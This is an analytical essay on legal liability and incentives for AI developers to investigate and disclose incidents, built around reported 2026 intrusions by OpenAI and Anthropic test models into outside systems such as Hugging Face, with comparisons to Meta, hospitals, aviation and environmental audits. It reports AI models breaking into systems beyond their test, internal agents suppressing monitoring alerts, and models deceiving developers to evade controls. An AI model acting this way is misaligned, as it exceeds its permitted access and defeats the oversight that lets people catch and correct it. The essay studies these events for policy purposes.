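Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the technical report also omits the prompt OpenAI gave its models, all code, and the messages between models that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference. She found the report less technical than Hugging Face's own. The missing messages are a minor omission, since OpenAI quoted several in its blog post.

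The prompt matters more, because if OpenAI clearly told its models to stay within the test, the company looks more careful and the models more misaligned. If it told them to succeed by any means, the intrusion looks more like the result of that instruction. Anthropic disclosed this information about its own tests, including that its prompts did not limit where Claude could search. OpenAI did not answer Forlini's question about why it left the prompt out, so its reason could have been security, legal caution or a belief that the prompt was unimportant.

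OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the break-in but not the warnings in May and June or OpenAI's response after 19 July. The two organisations received about 1,300 transcripts from that week containing the models' unedited reasoning, and METR praised this access as an excellent precedent. OpenAI therefore gave outsiders much more evidence about what its models did than about what its staff knew.

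### Does hacking law require someone to have meant it?

Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the 1980s with human hackers in mind. The Act punishes anyone who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and either obtains information or, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". Victims can also sue for their losses.

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, applies the Act to two competing accounts of the incidents. Some experts emphasised the models' autonomy, while others blamed "human hubris, not rogue AI", because people had chosen to disable the safeguards. The lawyers conclude that both accounts support liability. They cite *United States v. Morris*, in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread and caused damage without further direction. They also argue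 that it could count as reckless to run a capable hacking model without safeguards in a test environment with even a restricted connection to outside networks.

Their conclusion is plausible but hasty, because under the provision they rely on, recklessness applies to the damage, but the access must be intentional. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, even if he did not mean to damage them. In the lawyers' other example, *Bowen v. Porsche*, the carmaker deliberately sent a software update to a customer's car. OpenAI, by contrast, intended its models to attack a test target, not Hugging Face. As the security expert Marcus Hutchins says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the crime requires that "you knowingly hack a website".

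The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity, which came one day after the alert, helps victims prove access but not intent. If an AI assistant is a tool and its user is the one who accesses a computer, then OpenAI, which was using its own models, accessed Hugging Face. Describing the models as agents can still help a developer contest intent, because it can argue that they chose a target no employee had in mind.

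Calling the models defective products would not help victims under this Act either, because Congress excluded civil claims for negligent software design. Hugging Face would have to bring such a claim under state tort law, where negligence does not require intent.

OpenAI's published findings would be useful in a negligence case. In follow-up tests, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. It also reported that its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

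OpenAI can reply that some safeguards would have spoiled the test, because a model that refuses to hack cannot show how well it hacks. That is a reasonable defence for removing refusals but a weak one for leaving out monitoring, because the models could still have shown their abilities while staff watched. OpenAI's own report identifies monitoring as a precaution, and it would probably have worked.

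Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons for reducing any safeguard, the containment they are relying on and who approved the decision before they make the change. They say a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. This gives companies a reason to investigate and keep records, though a memo showing that managers recognised a serious risk and accepted it to save time would help the other side.

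### The Senate hearing of 30 September

Senator Josh Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents while preparing a bill on the subject. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He argued that people who recklessly make such a product should be responsible for the harm it does. Hawley used the word "product" to keep attention on the manufacturer, but the liability he described was based on fault.

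The law professor Paul Ohm encouraged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. He thought state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices could already support some civil cases.

Strict liability would make much of the dispute over wording irrelevant. Hugging Face would not need to prove what OpenAI's staff understood on 27 June, and OpenAI would gain little by saying that no human had directed the attack. But Hugging Face would still need to know whom to sue, and on 16 July it did not know whose model had attacked it. Another witness, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research, recommended preserving agents' written reasoning, which could help investigators trace an attack.

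Hawley had invited Sam Altman, who declined to attend. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived the previous Friday, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

### Lawsuits since the disclosures

In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all materials related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). When OpenAI published its technical report three weeks later, it had reason to expect that state lawyers would compare the report with its internal files.

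The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September, taking the position that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). LASST relies on a California hacking law that covers anyone who knowingly "causes" unauthorised access, and on AB 316 to block the defence that the AI acted autonomously (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). "Causes" fits a company whose software did the hacking better than the federal law's wording does, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. It alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were "running amok" (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*).

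OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". It could also point out that AB 316 refers to harm "to the plaintiff", but the models entered Hugging Face's systems, not LASST's.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack. The state's Attorney General dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, so it does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to hack Hugging Face. It wants a court to change how OpenAI operates and to take any profits from the risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

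The complaint also shows how quickly published research can become evidence. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. About a month later, it published research that found more capable models are harder to supervise. Boone reports that California cited both to argue that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive.

The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit singles out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". The complaint about selective enforcement is fair, but it also supports California's argument that the problem was foreseeable.

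### Candid or cornered?

OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, only one day after discovering it. By then, Hugging Face had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation and had involved law enforcement. OpenAI could probably not have kept its role secret for long, so the announcement is weak evidence that the company would disclose an intrusion nobody else had noticed.

The later details are better evidence of candour because Hugging Face could not have known about the warnings in May and June, or that OpenAI's monitoring would have caught the attack. OpenAI did publish these details under pressure. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more information and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the chief executive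 asked for details of the hack and $100 million worth of computing power. But OpenAI had promised a technical report before the attorneys general wrote to it. They had asked it to preserve evidence, not publish it, so a company minimising its liability could have waited for a court order.

Anthropic's disclosure was more clearly voluntary. The two organisations it reached had not detected the intrusions and might never have. If Anthropic had stayed silent, they would have had no reason to sue.

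Neither company's disclosures show that it had looked hard enough for intrusions beforehand. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, and only after the tests had ended, so the January intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months. Legal caution could explain the limited review, but so could a belief that a test environment without internet access needed little monitoring. Anthropic's account supports the second explanation, and its later search of 481 million transcripts is hard to reconcile with a policy of avoiding bad news. However, Anthropic began that search only after a competitor's models had attacked a victim that noticed.

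## Whether liability suppresses research and disclosure, and what counters it

The advice that OpenAI and Anthropic received from their lawyers about the 2026 intrusions is not public. More is known about Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, because judges have described in their rulings some of its lawyers' advice about research on teenagers.

### What Meta's lawyers told its researchers

The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023 under its consumer-protection law. In discovery, Meta handed over four documents containing messages between its researchers, then demanded them back under attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications between clients and lawyers about legal advice confidential. The messages were written between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta already faced related lawsuits in federal court.

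Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia read the documents in private and ruled against Meta in October 2025. In her *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, she wrote that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove," "block" and "limit" their research to reduce the company's potential liability. Privilege does not cover advice that furthers a crime, a fraud or comparable misconduct, and Williams found probable cause to believe that this advice did. Probable cause means reasonable grounds, which is much less than proof. She noted in a footnote that she had not decided whether Meta acted on the advice.

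Meta disagreed, saying that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Curley (2026) reports in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* that Williams refused to reconsider in January and accused the company of "sleight of hand" in how it now described the messages. The District's appeals court declined to overturn her orders in July. Its refusal does not mean it agreed with her, because it would have stepped in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026).

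A federal court in California read the same four documents and upheld the privilege. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, describes its reasoning, which differs from Williams's on each document:

| Document | Williams's reading | The federal court's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Lawyers advised removing passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable | Staff discussed changing a study proposal, but in the end did not |
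| 3 | Lawyers tried to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health | Staff discussed with lawyers how to redesign a study, and earlier versions survive |
| 4 | Lawyers advised on a presentation about teenagers' exposure to harmful content | Lawyers suggested edits to slides, the slides changed, and earlier versions survive |

The federal court thought Meta had not destroyed anything, because anyone could compare the drafts from before and after the lawyers' advice. It ordered Meta to produce the earlier drafts, so the plaintiffs can see what changed but not the advice itself.

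A state court in Los Angeles also sided with Meta. U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) quotes the court's ruling that privilege covers advice on "how that research should be characterized", as long as nobody destroys or conceals evidence. On that view, a lawyer could tell an AI developer's researchers to write that a model "isolates users" and to leave out the training reward that taught it to do so. A plaintiff could criticise the wording in court but could not read the lawyer's advice.

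The rulings establish that Meta's lawyers advised on the design and wording of research into harm to teenagers, and that at least one set of slides changed. Williams's view that the advice was meant to limit liability is credible, since she had read the messages and Meta did not dispute their contents. The rulings suggest, but do not establish, that the advice changed what Meta learned or told the public. Four documents cannot show how often this happened. Few such messages have become public, but privilege normally hides them, so they may not be rare.

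The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice regard much of this advice as ordinary. They argue that lawyers routinely review drafts to stop one employee's speculation from looking like the company's conclusion. They cite a guide for corporate lawyers on how to avoid creating the "Internal Document from Hell", which warns that an employee's note saying "this is negligence" could become damning evidence against the company. Some of these edits make documents more accurate. For example, an engineer who writes that a model "lied" may know only that its answer was false. But a lawyer concerned only with liability would leave inaccurate wording that flatters the company.

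In written answers to US senators, former Meta researcher Savage (2025) said that Meta's legal team had prevented her from doing original research on harm to children in virtual reality, so she relied on public app reviews. Meta has rejected such accounts and said that it has approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since 2022. Both accounts could be true, because a company can approve many studies while blocking the ones its lawyers fear most.

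### Project Mercury

The best-known allegation that Meta buried research concerns an experiment called Project Mercury. School districts suing Meta and other social media companies describe it in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). In late 2019, Meta planned to ask a random group of people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who kept using them. In a pilot, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then halted the project and did not publish the results.

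According to the plaintiffs, Meta's internal explanation was that bad press about the company had biased participants' answers. A staff researcher disagreed, writing that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that keeping quiet would look like tobacco companies "knowing cigs were bad and then keeping that info to themselves". In December 2020, a US senator asked in writing whether Facebook could determine if heavier use among teenage girls correlated with more signs of depression, and the company answered "No."

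Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the method was flawed. In a fuller statement quoted by LegalReader, he said that the pilot was meant to test whether the design could overcome expectation effects, and that it could not. The objection is reasonable, because people know whether they have quit Facebook, and those who have read that it makes people miserable may expect to feel better and report that they do. But it is a better reason to redesign the experiment than to stop studying the question.

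The filings show that Meta stopped a study after an unwelcome result and withheld the result, but they don't establish that liability was the reason. The explanation they quote concerns the media, and Meta could also have feared regulators, advertisers or users. Meta did not suppress all such research. It later worked with academics on a larger experiment before the 2020 US election. People who left Facebook for six weeks reported a small improvement in their emotional state (0.06 standard deviations), a result the academics published in 2025.

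The same filings contain better evidence about wording. Meta's researchers studied "problematic use", and when someone asked whether to call it addiction, a colleague answered "we would never want to say that!" A 2023 study of 4,000 teenagers began only after senior leaders had resolved a "legal escalation". Before it began, an employee objected to the study's catchy acronym because it would sound more interesting "when/if it leaks". The plaintiffs also say that an internal survey found severe problematic use among 3.1% of American Facebook users and mild problematic use among another 55%, but that Meta published 3.1% as an upper bound on the whole problem. If so, Meta made the problem look much smaller by narrowing its definition.

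Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, ending a trial (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). An AI developer might conclude that it is safer not to study its users, but a company that studies them less can still be sued. School districts also accuse Snap, the maker of Snapchat, of "willful blindness".

### The thinner record on AI developers

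No court has published comparable advice from an AI developer's lawyers. The closest case is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which became public on 9 October 2026. OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said they had violated policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

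The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face intrusion. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

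The timing of the dismissals is consistent with OpenAI being worried about lawsuits. State attorneys general had told it in August to preserve its files, and a nonprofit had sued it over the intrusion ten days before the dismissals became public. But OpenAI also had trade secrets and security details to protect, and outsiders have not seen the messages in dispute. The researchers blame corporate interests in general, without singling out liability.

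The dismissals could make other staff less candid, whatever the motive. An OpenAI engineer who reads both accounts cannot tell which messages to METR are safe to send, and will probably send fewer. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement.

Developers' agreements with outside evaluators also limit what the public learns. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators can publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

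Delaying publication could keep an embarrassing finding hidden until after a product launch, but it could also give engineers time to fix a security hole before attackers read about it. Text redacted as "confidential" could be a password or a message showing that managers ignored a warning. Readers could judge the redactions better if evaluators published the number of them and the reason for each. Developers also have a reason to withhold their lawyers' analysis, because a company that voluntarily shows privileged analysis to an outsider usually loses the right to keep it from plaintiffs.

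None of this shows that liability caused OpenAI to dismiss anyone, or caused either company to seek the right to redact. Both companies have also given outsiders more access than any law required.

### Hospitals that admit their mistakes

Other industries have tried to protect people who report mistakes, and some have measured the results. Hospitals are a useful comparison because, like AI developers, they risk creating evidence against themselves when they explain an injury.

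In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began investigating injuries promptly and telling patients what they had found. They apologised and offered compensation for unreasonable care. When the care had been reasonable, they explained why and defended any lawsuit. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) reports that after the change, new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. Total liability costs fell by about 59%. But the study had no comparison hospitals, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan during part of the period.

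Research in Massachusetts dealt better with that problem. *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (Kachalia et al., 2018) compared four hospitals that adopted a similar programme with others that did not. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, and liability did not get worse at any of them. Mello and colleagues (2017) found that 91% of the incidents in the Massachusetts programme did not qualify for compensation. The median payment for those that did was $75,000, and only 5% of all incidents led to a claim or lawsuit.

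These results surprised some experts. In New York in the 1980s, fewer than 2% of hospital patients injured by negligence filed a claim, so telling patients about mistakes seemed likely to produce many new claims. Hospitals may have avoided this by offering money along with the explanation.

Most US states have apology laws, which keep a doctor's apology out of court but leave the doctor liable for the mistake. Many of these laws protect only expressions of sympathy, not admissions of fault. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, examined eight years of claims from a national insurer that covered 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty. The laws did not reduce malpractice claims. For doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, they increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. An apology can alert a patient to a mistake, and she can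 still look for other evidence of it if the apology is inadmissible.

If AI developers resemble hospitals, merely keeping their incident reports out of court would do little to reduce lawsuits. A developer would be following a more promising model, that of Michigan's hospitals, if it told Ana's barista why the assistant had ordered the wrong chemical and offered to pay her medical bills. This would be harder for AI developers, because Michigan's hospitals employed most of the doctors involved and largely insured themselves, so one organisation could admit the mistake and pay for it. With an AI assistant, the developer and the deployer might each wait for the other to do so. Patients also usually know that something went wrong, but if an assistant slightly favoured expensive suppliers, disclosure could create 100,000 claims from customers who had noticed nothing.

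### Pilots and factories

In 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting system the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the system in 1976.

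A pilot who reports a violation to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension if it was inadvertent and she has not broken the rules in the previous five years. The protection excludes crimes and accidents, and NASA removes names before sharing the reports. The system has collected more than two million reports, which shows that people will report mistakes to a body that cannot punish them. The total does not show how many crashes the reports prevented, since aircraft and training also improved over the same decades.

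The protection applies to individuals facing a regulator and does not shield airlines from victims' claims, so victims lose no compensation. A similar body for AI could have received a report from the OpenAI staff who saw warnings in June 2026, weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. But pilots have an unusually strong reason to report hazards, because they are usually on the plane. They also have a reason to word their reports carefully, since they would lose the protection if they described a mistake as deliberate.

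Environmental regulators have tried to protect companies instead. From 1993, more than 20 US states passed laws that kept companies' environmental audits out of court, reduced penalties for violations the companies reported, or both. The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed factories in 1998 and found little sign that these laws led to more audits. The Environmental Protection Agency refused to keep audits out of court but offered to waive the punitive part of a fine if a company discovered a violation in a systematic audit, disclosed it promptly and fixed it. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations companies disclosed under this policy were typically minor, such as missing paperwork, compared with those the agency found itself.

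An AI developer offered the same deal might report hundreds of harmless errors and leave out the one that could lead to a large lawsuit, so the number of reports would be a poor measure of candour. A better measure would be whether the developer had already reported the serious incidents that a regulator discovered in other ways.

### How six legal rules change the incentives

Each of the rules below reduces the disadvantages of investigating or disclosing, or increases those of staying silent. Each also depends on how someone classifies an event, so a developer can sometimes follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose.

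**Attorney-client privilege** encourages a company to ask its lawyers frank questions. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. The barista's lawyers could therefore still obtain the order log and question the engineers.

The privilege can also make investigations worse. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 people who respond to data breaches and found that lawyers often told outside investigators not to recommend security improvements, and restricted who inside the company could read the findings. This is probably the existing evidence most relevant to AI incidents, since the investigations are similar and the lawyers aimed to keep the results from plaintiffs.

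A developer could try to extend the privilege by marking an ordinary safety test "prepared at the request of counsel", but courts do not have to accept the label. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on a data breach because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit.

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents a plaintiff from using a safety fix made after an injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. If the developer adds a confirmation step for hazardous orders after the barista's injury, she cannot cite the new step as proof that the old design was defective. Without this rule, a developer might leave a dangerous product unchanged until the lawsuit ended.

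The protection applies only to measures taken after the injury in question, so a customer hurt next month could use this month's repair as evidence. A developer that updates its model every few weeks will often face this problem. Courts generally do not extend the protection to the investigation that led to the repair, and California does not apply its version of the rule to strict liability claims over defects.

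Under Rule 407, wording can matter in engineering records and in court. An engineer might record "updated ordering logic" instead of "model ignored the hazard restriction", and a plaintiff would then learn little from the record of a protected repair. If the developer claims in court that a safer design was impossible, the plaintiff can use the repair to show that it was feasible. If the developer says only that the old design was a reasonable compromise, evidence of the repair will probably be excluded.

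**Compulsory incident reports** remove the choice to stay silent. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report within 72 hours from January 2027. California exempts the reports from its public-records law, which makes them less useful to plaintiffs and so less risky to file.

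SB 53 covers four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

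A developer could avoid reporting under some of these categories by describing misaligned behaviour as a bug. It could record the barista's injury as an "ordering error" instead of a loss of control, or write that a model "failed to trigger the monitor" instead of recording deception. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so its place in the fourth category would depend on whether the models had deceived OpenAI and on what the test was designed to elicit.

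Describing the AI as a tool is useful to the developer here, whereas describing it as an agent was more useful to OpenAI in contesting intent under hacking law. A developer might therefore tell a regulator that its software malfunctioned but tell a court that its model chose an unforeseen target.

Early reports can be honest but wrong, as Anthropic's first account of its models' intrusions was. A three-day deadline makes such mistakes more likely, so developers should also have to correct their reports.

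Fines may not be large enough to overcome fear of lawsuits. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. If reporting an incident adds two percentage points to the chance of a $100 million claim, reporting costs the developer an average of $2 million. The developer would then lose less money by not reporting, even if it were certain to be fined, unless it also feared for its reputation.

Lawmakers could make careful wording less useful to developers by requiring them to report specific events that outsiders can observe. American aircraft operators must report an in-flight fire, whatever caused it. A similar list for AI could include a system entering another company's computer without permission or disabling a monitoring tool. A developer would then have to report the event before deciding whether to call it misalignment.

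**Whistleblower protection** makes it riskier for a company to hide what its staff know. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague able to correct the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

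An outside evaluator such as METR is not on that list, so the Act might not protect a researcher who spoke candidly to one. A developer can also give a different reason for a dismissal, such as mishandling confidential information. SB 53 partly addresses this. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But if the company's files describe the problem as a routine bug, she will find it harder to show that she reasonably feared a catastrophe.

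**Independent audits** create a record the developer does not write. If an auditor will look for a fault anyway, the developer gains less by not testing for it. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

The developer's choice of words can still determine what the auditor examines. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own safety policy will find little wrong if the policy promises "appropriate" monitoring. A company could also classify embarrassing cases as product defects and then ask for an audit of its misalignment cases, which would miss them. OpenAI similarly left out earlier warnings when it asked METR to study a single week of the Hugging Face affair. Auditors who can draw their own sample from the raw transcripts depend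 less on the developer's categories.

Safe harbours reduce liability for companies that meet a stated standard. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against some data-breach lawsuits if they follow a recognised cybersecurity programme. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their products. In return, developers would have to publish technical details about their models and document how the models are known to fail. The bill would not protect reckless developers.

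A safe harbour could reverse the usual penalty for knowing about a fault, because a developer would keep its protection only if it disclosed the fault. But if the law covers only "known" failures, the developer still has a reason not to look for more. It could also disclose only that its assistant "may occasionally place incorrect orders", which is true but would not have warned Ana about the hazardous chemical. A better standard would require the developer to run specified tests and publish the results, including how often the assistant ordered hazardous goods that nobody had requested, even if the developer calls those orders bugs.
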